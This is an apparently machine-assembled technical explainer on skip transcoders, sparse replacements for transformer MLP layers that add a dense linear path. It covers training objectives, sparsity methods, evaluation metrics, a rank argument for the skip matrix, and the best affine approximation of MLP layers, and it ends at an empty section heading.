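# Skip transcoders: adding a linear path to sparse replacements for MLP layers

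## What is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer?

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model in a form people can inspect. An MLP layer computes its output through thousands of hidden units, many of which have no simple description. A transcoder maps the same inputs to approximately the same outputs through even more units, but only a small number of them are active at a time, and people can often say in a phrase what each one responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, substitute transcoders for MLP layers so that they can follow a computation through the model step by step. A skip transcoder adds a dense linear path directly from the input to the output.

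### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which works on every position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the first detailed study of transcoders, write the two steps of a block as additions:

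$$r_{\text{mid}} = r + \text{Attention}(r, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = r_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(r_{\text{mid}})$$

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Most current models rescale the vector just before passing it to the MLP layer. Below, $x$ is the MLP layer's input after any rescaling, and $y = \text{MLP}(x)$ is its output. Both are vectors with $d$ entries.

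The ordinary MLP layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The entries of the vector in the middle are the layer's neurons. A common choice of $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; GELU is similar but smooth. Without $\phi$, the two matrices would combine into a single linear map.

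Many newer models use a gated form, in which each neuron is the product of two readings of the input, only one of which passes through $\phi$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the two forms at equal size and amount of computation. After full pre-training, the model with ReLU layers reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 on held-out text (lower is better), against 1.633 and 1.636 for models with the two best gated layers, GEGLU and SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen are among the model families that later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

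Studying such a layer neuron by neuron often fails in language models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained this with the hypothesis of superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, but features that are rarely present rarely interfere, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of what remains. In the paper's experiments, a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important when all five were usually present, and began to store more once the features became sparse. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that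 polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because features that do not overlap at all still produce them if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer packs many sparse features into few dimensions, a natural remedy is to fit a wider model with sparse activity and hope that its units line up with the features. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the transcoder both do this, and they share one architecture. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, slightly simplified:

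$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad g(x) = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, and $\sigma$ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. Each entry is called a latent. A latent's encoder direction, its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines when it is active. When active, the latent adds its decoder direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the output in proportion to its activation. Many papers call latents "features", but that word also refers to the properties that the model itself is thought to represent, and it is an open question whether latents match those properties.

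What separates an SAE from a transcoder is the target of training:

$$\text{SAE: minimise } \lVert x - g(x)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Transcoder: minimise } \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

An SAE breaks down a state of the model by reconstructing the activations it receives, which may come from the residual stream or from an MLP layer's output. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so each latent pairs a condition on the input with an effect on the output.

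Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why this matters with surnames. Suppose that a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and finds on one prompt that an early latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent. On the next prompt the same early latent may have no such effect, and an English surname may drive the later one instead. The path between the two SAEs runs through thousands of neurons whose nonlinearities respond differently to each input, so the researcher learns about one prompt and not about the layer. With transcoders the nonlinear neurons drop out of the path. The direct contribution of latent $i$ to the input of latent $j$ in a later layer is

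$$f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the first latent and $e_j$ the encoder direction of the second. Only $f_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights. The same trick works on token embeddings: for one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which tokens in the vocabulary would excite it most, and got "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European and mostly Polish surnames.

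The formula describes the transcoders, and it describes the model only to the extent that the transcoders are accurate. Shi and colleagues add that the formula takes the attention patterns as given and does not show whether latent $j$ will exceed its threshold.

Early comparisons of accuracy gave conflicting results. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as faithful as SAEs at the same sparsity in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. According to Shi and colleagues, however, the first Gemma Scope release found them worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Differences in tuning may explain the conflict. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a cleaner test, using a model whose MLP computation is known by construction and whose layer output is a sparse sum of known vectors. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the average cosine similarity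 between its decoder directions and the true vectors was 52.6% higher. Unlike an ordinary MLP layer, though, this layer has exactly the form a transcoder assumes.

Another, newer doubt is whether transcoders find much that the neurons don't already capture. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match a single neuron. In late layers, such latents account for around half of all latent activity. The remaining latents varied more between training runs, but they included concepts that no single neuron captures, such as specific two-word phrases.

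### How TopK and JumpReLU keep latents sparse

The first SAEs and transcoders used ReLU for $\sigma$ and added a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty. This penalty makes latents sparse, but it also shrinks the activations of the latents that do fire, so they are systematically too small.

Suppose a latent's encoder produces about 5 when its feature is present and anything up to 1 when it is absent. With a plain ReLU, the latent can activate even when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 1 prevents this but also reduces every 5 to a 4. The two activation functions now in common use avoid this problem by determining whether a latent is active separately from estimating how active it is.

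TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied it to language models. Its advantage is that researchers can choose the number of active latents in advance and train without a sparsity penalty.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

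With $\theta = 1$, JumpReLU removes the false signals in the example and leaves the 5 unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) trains the thresholds by directly penalising the number of active latents. This count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary training would never move a threshold. The paper therefore substitutes an artificial gradient whenever a value falls in a narrow window around the threshold, and proves that, averaged over a batch, this estimates the true gradient of the expected loss. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets a complicated token use more latents than a simple one, but the final sparsity depends on a penalty coefficient that researchers have to tune.

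### How to measure a replacement

A replacement has to be sparse, accurate and readable, and each property needs its own measure. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token.

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

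Here $y$ is the layer's true output, $\hat{y}$ is the replacement's output and $\bar{y}$ is the average true output. A perfect replacement has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the average has an FVU of 1. For example, if four tokens have true outputs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their average is (0, 0), and the squared distances from it are 9, 9, 1 and 1, with a mean of 5. If a transcoder gets the first two outputs right and returns (0, 0) for the other two, its squared errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, so its FVU is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. This transcoder explains 90% of the variance even though it has lost the second coordinate entirely. If later layers rely on that coordinate, the damage to the model can be much greater than the FVU suggests.

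Researchers therefore also test the replacement inside the model. To measure the loss increase they record how well the original model predicts the next token across a body of text, put the sparse model's output in place of the real layer's, and record how much worse the predictions become. A related test uses the KL divergence between the original model's distribution $p$ over next tokens and the altered model's distribution $q$:

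$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The loss increase measures the difference in how well the two models predict the text, so it can be zero even when their predictions differ, if worse predictions on some tokens offset better ones on others. KL divergence compares the models' predictions directly and is zero only when they are identical.

A replacement can reconstruct an MLP layer's output less accurately than another and still preserve the model's behaviour better. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer and trained one linear map to correct the result. This crude replacement had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. However, the linear map's training objective included KL divergence,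 which gave it an advantage over transcoders trained only on reconstruction.

Readability is the hardest of the three to measure. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents from Pythia-410M by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. This method does not scale to millions of latents, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses language models instead. One model is given 40 short passages on which a latent is active and writes an explanation of the latent. A scoring model then uses that explanation to make predictions about other passages. In the detection test, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each passage. In the fuzzing test, some tokens are marked, and it predicts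 whether the latent is active on them. An explanation that names the right words but misses the contexts in which they activate the latent can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so researchers often report both scores or their average.

These automated interpretability scores measure only how well an explanation predicts when a latent is active. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs; its detection score was 0.6. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

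### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder in the basic sense serves one layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from every layer up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

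A single latent can then represent something the model builds up over several layers, which shortens the attribution graphs researchers draw to explain a model's answer to a prompt. When the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model replaced all of that model's MLP layers at once, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of their test prompts.

Current CLTs still leave a good deal of variance unexplained. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on Qwen3-8B-Base, with FVUs from 27% to 32%. With ten latents per layer, the FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. TopK did clearly better than JumpReLU, with an FVU of 27.6% using 360 active latents across the whole model, compared with 32.2% using 452. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found JumpReLU equal or slightly better in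 single-layer SAEs, so the ranking seems to depend on the setting and the training recipe.

### Latents spent on a linear map

Part of what an MLP layer computes may be linear. Suppose its output is $Ax$ plus a nonlinear remainder, where $A$ is a fixed matrix. $A$ needs no sparse explanation, since it does the same thing to every input, but a transcoder still has to build $Ax$ from its latents and a constant. Only a few latents are active on any input, and Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observe in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that any one pattern of sparse activations amounts to a low-rank linear map. With 32 active latents, the output can depend on at most 32 directions of an input that has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

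The transcoder can get around this by using different latents on different tokens. If the input contains a feature with direction $v$, a latent can detect $v$ and write $Av$. That latent then seems to show how the layer treats this particular feature, although the layer has only applied the same matrix $A$ that it applies to every input. Paulo and colleagues call this "the redundant work of translating the linear map", and each active latent used for it leaves one fewer for the nonlinear remainder.

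## What does the skip connection add, and why might it help?

A skip transcoder gives the linear part of the work to a matrix of its own, so that the latents no longer have to build it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose write the model as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's whole output, which estimates $\text{MLP}(x)$. The layer's input has $d$ entries and the transcoder has $m$ latents. The encoder has an $m \times d$ matrix $W_1$ and a bias $b_1$, and the decoder has a $d \times m$ matrix $W_2$. TopK leaves $k$ latents active. These parts and the constant $b_2$ make up an ordinary transcoder.

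The skip connection adds the term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, where $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. This term applies to every token and has no activation function. Together with $b_2$, it forms an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant.

Suppose a layer with four inputs doubles each of them and adds $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ to its fourth output. A plain transcoder with ReLU latents needs two latents for each input, one for positive values and one for negative values, so four of its eight latents are active on a typical token. A skip transcoder can set $W_{\text{skip}}$ to twice the identity matrix and compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with a single latent, which is active only when $x_1$ is positive.

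Adding a skip connection to an SAE would defeat its purpose, because an identity skip matrix would reproduce the input perfectly without using any latents. The skip is useful in a transcoder because the input and the target differ.

### How the parts learn together

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose start training with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the average MLP output, so the untrained model returns that average for every input. They then train all the parts together to minimise only the squared error. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, and the loss does not penalise a large or dense skip matrix.

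The gradient for $W_{\text{skip}}$ on one token is proportional to the output error multiplied by the input. At the start, its average over the data is proportional to the covariance between the layer's inputs and outputs, so training begins fitting the matrix to their linear relationship from the first step. The encoder's gradient is zero on that step, because the error reaches $W_1$ only through $W_2$, which is still zero.

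The skip also learns from far more data than any one latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used the same equation and starting values for a transcoder with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time, so the average latent is active on one token in 1,024. Each training batch held 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. All of them contribute to the gradient of $W_{\text{skip}}$, but only about 128 contribute to that of an average latent. The skip therefore probably fits much of the linear relationship early, and the latents specialise in what remains.

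Training the parts together has a less convenient consequence: $W_{\text{skip}}$ need not be the best linear approximation of the layer. For a given set of latents, the best skip matrix is the linear regression of whatever the latents leave over. A one-dimensional layer that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ shows how much freedom this allows:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = 0\cdot x + \text{ReLU}(x) = 1\cdot x + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

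The first solution has a skip weight of 0 and a latent for positive inputs, while the second has a skip weight of 1 and a latent for negative ones. Both are exact and use one latent, so their squared error is the same. Someone who interpreted the skip weight as the linear part of the layer would get a different answer from each solution.

McDougall and colleagues use another recipe for the skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2, their set of sparse models for Gemma 3. Their latents use JumpReLU, and the loss adds a penalty that pulls the number of active latents towards a target $L^\star$:

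$$\lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert z\rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. A further penalty discourages latents that are active very often. Neither penalty applies to the skip. The second one probably makes the skip more valuable, since a plain transcoder can no longer cheaply keep a group of latents switched on to imitate a linear map.

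### The rank argument

The argument for a dense matrix is based on how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the output can change.

Suppose that a plain transcoder has a set $S$ of active latents on some token. Unless the input lies exactly on a boundary where a latent switches on or off, a small enough change leaves the same latents active. Near that input the transcoder is

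$$f(x) = \sum_{i \in S}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)\,d_i + b_2$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, $b_i$ its bias and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Differentiating gives

$$J_{\text{plain}}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} d_i e_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. A sum of $k$ such matrices has rank at most $k$.

The Jacobian of an ordinary MLP layer has a similar form, with one term per neuron:

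$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\phi'(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

The diagonal matrix holds the slope of the activation function at each neuron. With GELU, almost no slopes are exactly zero, so thousands of neurons contribute and the rank can reach $d$. With ReLU, inactive neurons have zero slope and contribute nothing, but the active neurons can still far outnumber a transcoder's active latents. In a gated layer, each neuron contributes two terms, one for each of its input projections.

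Paulo and Belrose worked on Pythia 160M, which has $d = 768$. With 32 active latents, a plain transcoder does not respond to small changes in at least 736 of its 768 input dimensions. It may still give the right output on every token it receives. However, researchers often test a circuit by adding or removing something earlier in the model and observing the effect. These tests depend on the replacement responding to the change as the original layer would.

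The argument proves that a limit exists, but not how much error it causes. Rank counts every direction of response equally, however weak. The singular values of the Jacobian measure how strong the responses are, and the best rank-$k$ approximation loses only those after the $k$ largest. If the 32 largest accounted for nearly all of a layer's response, a plain transcoder could in principle do very well.

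Adding the skip changes the Jacobian to

$$J_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i \in S} d_i e_i^{\top}$$

Since $W_{\text{skip}}$ can have rank $d$, the model can now respond to an input change in any direction. The latents only have to supply the difference between the layer's response on a given token and the shared response that $W_{\text{skip}}$ provides on every token.

### What a constant matrix cannot repair

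The skip matrix is the same for every input, so it cancels when we compare the responses to two inputs:

$$J_{\text{skip}}(x) - J_{\text{skip}}(x') = \sum_{i \in S} d_i e_i^{\top} - \sum_{i \in S'} d_i e_i^{\top}$$

The right-hand side has rank at most $2k$, the same bound as without a skip. In the real layer, the corresponding difference can have rank $d$, because the slopes of thousands of neurons may change from one token to the next.

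Imagine a layer that applies a matrix $A$ to tokens in ordinary prose and a matrix $B$ to tokens in computer code. The skip matrix could equal $A$, and prose would then need no latents, but on code the latents would have to supply $B - A$. A compromise between the two matrices divides the burden without removing it, because for any choice of $W_{\text{skip}}$

$$\text{rank}(A - W_{\text{skip}}) + \text{rank}(B - W_{\text{skip}}) \ge \text{rank}(A - B)$$

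With 32 active latents, no skip matrix gives the right response on both kinds of text if $A - B$ has rank above 64. Some designs address this by choosing among several linear transforms for each token.

A linear path also cannot filter out weak interference between features. Suppose that two feature directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, and that the input contains the first feature at strength 10 but not the second. The input's projection onto the second direction is then 1. A latent for the second feature with a threshold of 1 stays off, but a skip matrix that responds to that direction still adds the corresponding output. If the original layer is linear in that direction, it passes on the same interference, so the skip should reproduce it. If the layer filters the interference out, the skip introduces an error that the latents have to cancel.

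This matters for McDougall and colleagues' second reason for adding the skip, which is cross-layer superposition, where a single feature is spread over latents in several layers. For example, an MLP layer might read a feature already in the residual stream and write a rotated copy of it. A plain transcoder would need a latent for this, and so would the transcoder of every later layer that did something similar, so one feature would look like many steps of computation. McDougall and colleagues expect a skip to carry such copies, leaving the decoder for "genuinely new or nonlinear structure". They call this more faithful to the model, but that is true only where the layer treats the feature linearly.

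### What the skip costs

The skip connection adds relatively few parameters. Its matrix has $d^2$ entries, while each latent has $d$ encoder weights, $d$ decoder weights and one bias, so the skip has about as many parameters as $d/2$ latents. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models for which Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained skip transcoders, has $d = 2304$. Its skip matrix therefore has about 5.3 million entries, equivalent to about 1,152 latents. A transcoder with 131,072 latents has about 604 million encoder and decoder weights, so the skip adds less than 1%. With 16,384 latents, the transcoder has about 75 million of these weights, and the skip adds 7%.

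The proportion is $d/2m$, so it is highest for narrow transcoders on wide models. In Gemma 3 27B, where $d$ is 5,376, a skip adds about 16% to the parameters of a transcoder with 16,384 latents. McDougall and colleagues give the extra parameters as one reason why a skip improves reconstruction. This is very unlikely to be the main reason for wide transcoders, because adding 1,152 latents to 131,072 should make little difference.

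The skip looks much larger if we count only the weights used on each token. In Gemma 2 2B, 32 active latents use about 147,000 weights, while the skip uses all 5.3 million of its weights, 36 times as many. To replace a full-rank skip with ReLU latents, a transcoder would need two latents for each of 2,304 directions, one for positive values and one for negative. Half of these 4,608 extra latents would be active on practically every token, raising L0 from 32 to 2,336. So a skip transcoder with an L0 of 32 does much more computation than a plain transcoder with the same L0, because L0 doesn't count the skip.

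### From the layer's output to the residual stream

A skip transcoder for an MLP layer can also predict the residual stream after the layer, without any further training. If the transcoder reads the residual stream $r_{\text{mid}}$ directly, adding its output to the stream gives

$$r_{\text{mid}} + f(r_{\text{mid}}) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 r_{\text{mid}} + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,r_{\text{mid}} + b_2$$

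The transformer adds the true MLP output to the same vector, so the left-hand side is an estimate of $r_{\text{next}}$. The right-hand side is still a skip transcoder, but its skip matrix is now $W_{\text{skip}} + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Converting a plain transcoder in this way gives a skip transcoder whose skip matrix is $I$. Without any skip, a sparse model of $r_{\text{next}}$ would have to use latents to copy the stream.

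The conversion adds the same vector to the target and the estimate, so the squared error stays the same. The FVU changes because it divides that error by the variance of the target. If the residual stream has ten times the variance of the MLP output, an FVU of 0.2 becomes 0.02 for the same transcoder, so FVU scores for the two targets are not comparable.

In practice the identity trick often needs an adjustment. Dunefsky and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues both take the transcoder's input after the normalisation that precedes the MLP layer. RMSNorm, the version in Gemma, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so $r_{\text{mid}}$ and $2r_{\text{mid}}$ become the same input $x$, and no fixed matrix can recover the original from it. This can be fixed by adding the unnormalised $r_{\text{mid}}$ to the transcoder's output instead of changing $W_{\text{skip}}$. In Pythia, as Dunefsky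 and colleagues note, the attention and MLP layers run in parallel on the same stream, so the attention layer's output also has to be added to the sum of the stream and the MLP output.

### Skips in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder can have skips as well. According to McDougall and colleagues, each skip goes only from a layer's MLP input to the MLP output of that same layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} z^{\ell'} + W_{\text{skip}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b^{\ell}$$

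The sum over layers is the same as in an ordinary CLT, where $z^{\ell'}$ denotes the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. Limiting each skip to its own layer fits the model's structure, because an MLP layer computes its output from its own input alone. That input already includes whatever earlier layers have written into the residual stream. Limiting the skips this way also saves parameters. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and needs 26 skip matrices, while a skip for every pair of layers that the latents connect would require 351.

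McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models and single-layer transcoders for all five sizes. They released each configuration with and without skip connections, so other researchers can compare the two directly.

### Where the idea and the name come from

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, introduced the skip transcoder in two papers published in January 2025. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose named the design a "sparse skip transcoder" and compared it with plain transcoders and SAEs. Paulo and Belrose used it in another experiment and said that the skip improved the approximation without lowering interpretability scores. In deep learning, a skip connection is a path that carries a layer's input around the layer, as the residual stream does in a transformer.

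In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead credit Dunefsky and colleagues with both the theory that MLP layers are partly linear and the use of a skip connection to capture the linear part. This appears to be a mistake, because Dunefsky and colleagues define only the plain transcoder and do not argue in their paper that MLP layers are partly linear. They do cite their earlier post on approximating MLP layers with linear maps, which may explain the confusion.

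The first version of *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the term "skip SAE" for a plain transcoder, a sparse model that reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. Unlike a skip transcoder, this model has no linear path around the latents. A later version calls it a transcoder.

The skip became part of EleutherAI's standard transcoder design. In a later blog post, EleutherAI tested a faster kind of encoder, based on product key memory, in transcoders for the small model SmolLM 2 135M. Both the new transcoders and the TopK baselines have skips.

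In an early use of the skip transcoder, Paulo and Belrose tried to rewrite part of a language model in plain English. They trained a skip transcoder on the MLP layer in the sixth block of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens of text, and had a language model write an explanation of each latent. They then replaced the encoder with Llama 3 Instruct 8B, which read each explanation together with a passage of text and predicted, on a scale from zero to ten, how active the latent should be on the last token. They rescaled these predictions so that each latent had a realistic distribution of activations, applied TopK, and fed the result back into Pythia.

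With its real encoder, the transcoder raised Pythia's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data. When every activation was simulated from an explanation, the loss matched a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, which was about as bad as replacing the MLP output with zeros. The main problem was false positives. The simulator correctly classified around 80% of inactive latents, but even at 99% it would wrongly switch on more than 300 per token, ten times the number that should be active. Rescaling removed many false positives but also switched off latents that should have been active.

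These failures concern the explanations, but the skip would have limited the project even if the simulation had been perfect, because the explanations covered only the latents. The skip matrix for this layer has 589,824 entries, and none had an explanation in English. Paulo and Belrose left analyzing the matrix to future work. So did Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, who suggested that a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate pairs of input and output directions, might make it readable.

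## How much of an MLP layer is linear?

A skip matrix is useful only if the MLP layer has a substantial linear part. The better an affine map can approximate the layer, the larger that part is.

### The best affine approximation

For a layer $f$ and a distribution of inputs $x$, the best affine approximation is the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - (Ax + b)\rVert^2$$

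This is ordinary least-squares regression of the layer's outputs on its inputs, and it has an exact solution:

$$A = \text{Cov}[f(x), x]\;\text{Cov}[x]^{-1}, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[f(x)] - A\,\mathbb{E}[x]$$

This map's $R^2$ is the share of the output variance it explains, which equals 1 minus its FVU. $R^2$ depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so a layer can be nearly linear on one kind of text and not on another.

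Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, show how to calculate $A$ and $b$ from the layer's weights and the mean and covariance of its inputs, provided that the inputs are Gaussian. The calculation relies on Stein's lemma, which replaces a covariance with an average derivative. For a single standard Gaussian variable $z$, the density $p(z)$ satisfies $p'(z) = -z\,p(z)$, and integration by parts gives

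$$\mathbb{E}[z\,g(z)] = -\int g(z)\,p'(z)\,dz = \int g'(z)\,p(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}[g'(z)]$$

This holds for any function $g$ that does not grow too fast, and a kink like the one in ReLU does no harm. For a vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, write $x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}z$. Applying the identity to each entry of $z$ gives $\mathbb{E}[f(x)z^{\top}] = \mathbb{E}[J(x)]\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ turns the left-hand side into the covariance of output and input, so

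$$\text{Cov}[f(x), x] = \mathbb{E}[J(x)]\,\Sigma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A = \mathbb{E}[J(x)]$$

For Gaussian inputs, then, the best linear map is the layer's average Jacobian. In an ordinary MLP layer this is

$$A = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})]\big)\,W_{\text{in}}$$

The slope of ReLU is 1 when a neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so the average slope is the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron. The best linear map keeps each neuron's input and output directions and scales its contribution by that fraction.

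A gated neuron instead computes $\phi(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are linear functions of the input. If $\phi$ were the identity and the inputs had mean zero, the neuron's average Jacobian would be zero, so it would have no linear part. The $\phi$ in SwiGLU is positive on average for such inputs, so the neuron's linear part includes $u$ multiplied by the average of $\phi(g)$.

### Two neurons

A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(z)$ for a standard Gaussian $z$ is active half the time, so its best linear fit has slope 0.5 and variance $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The neuron's output has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square 0.5, so its variance is $0.5 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$. The linear fit therefore explains $0.25/0.341$, or about 73%, of the variance.

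Raising the threshold to 2 leaves the neuron $\text{ReLU}(z-2)$ active on only 2.3% of inputs, so the best slope is about 0.023 and the line explains about 9% of the variance. When $z = 3$, the neuron's output is 1 and the line's is 0.08. With a threshold of −2, the neuron is active on most inputs and the line explains most of the variance.

| Neuron | Share of inputs on which it is active | Best slope | Variance the line explains |
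|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(z+2)$ | 97.7% | 0.977 | 99.5% |
| $\text{ReLU}(z)$ | 50% | 0.5 | 73% |
| $\text{ReLU}(z-2)$ | 2.3% | 0.023 | 9% |

A linear term therefore fits densely active units well and rarely active ones badly. This is encouraging for the skip transcoder, because sparse latents are good at capturing the rare events that a linear map misses.

### The best skip depends on the latents

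The simplest way to divide the work would be to fit the best affine map first and leave the rest to the latents. For a layer that computes only $\text{ReLU}(z)$, this turns out badly. Subtracting the best line's slope leaves

$$\text{ReLU}(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}z = \tfrac{1}{2}|z| = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-z)$$

With a skip of $z/2$, the latents have to reproduce $|z|/2$. Doing this exactly takes two latents, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and one of them is always active. Without a skip, a single latent computes $\text{ReLU}(z)$ exactly and is active only half the time. The skip that explains the most variance by itself therefore doubles both the number of latents and the L0.

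When the skip and the latents are trained together, the slope can settle at 0 or 1, which avoids this because either slope needs only one latent. With a slope of 0, however, the latent carries all of $\text{ReLU}(z)$, including the 73% of the variance that a line could have explained. The latents of a skip transcoder therefore do not always carry only the nonlinear part of the layer.

Stein's lemma also shows how far the two skips can differ. With Gaussian inputs and ReLU latents, the best skip for a given set of latents is

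$$W_{\text{skip}} = \mathbb{E}[J_{\text{MLP}}(x)] - \sum_i p_i\,d_i e_i^{\top}$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which latent $i$ is active. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand barely changes the skip, while one that is active on half of all tokens changes it a great deal. Many rare latents can still add up to a large difference if they read and write similar directions.

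### Why the residual stream looks almost linear

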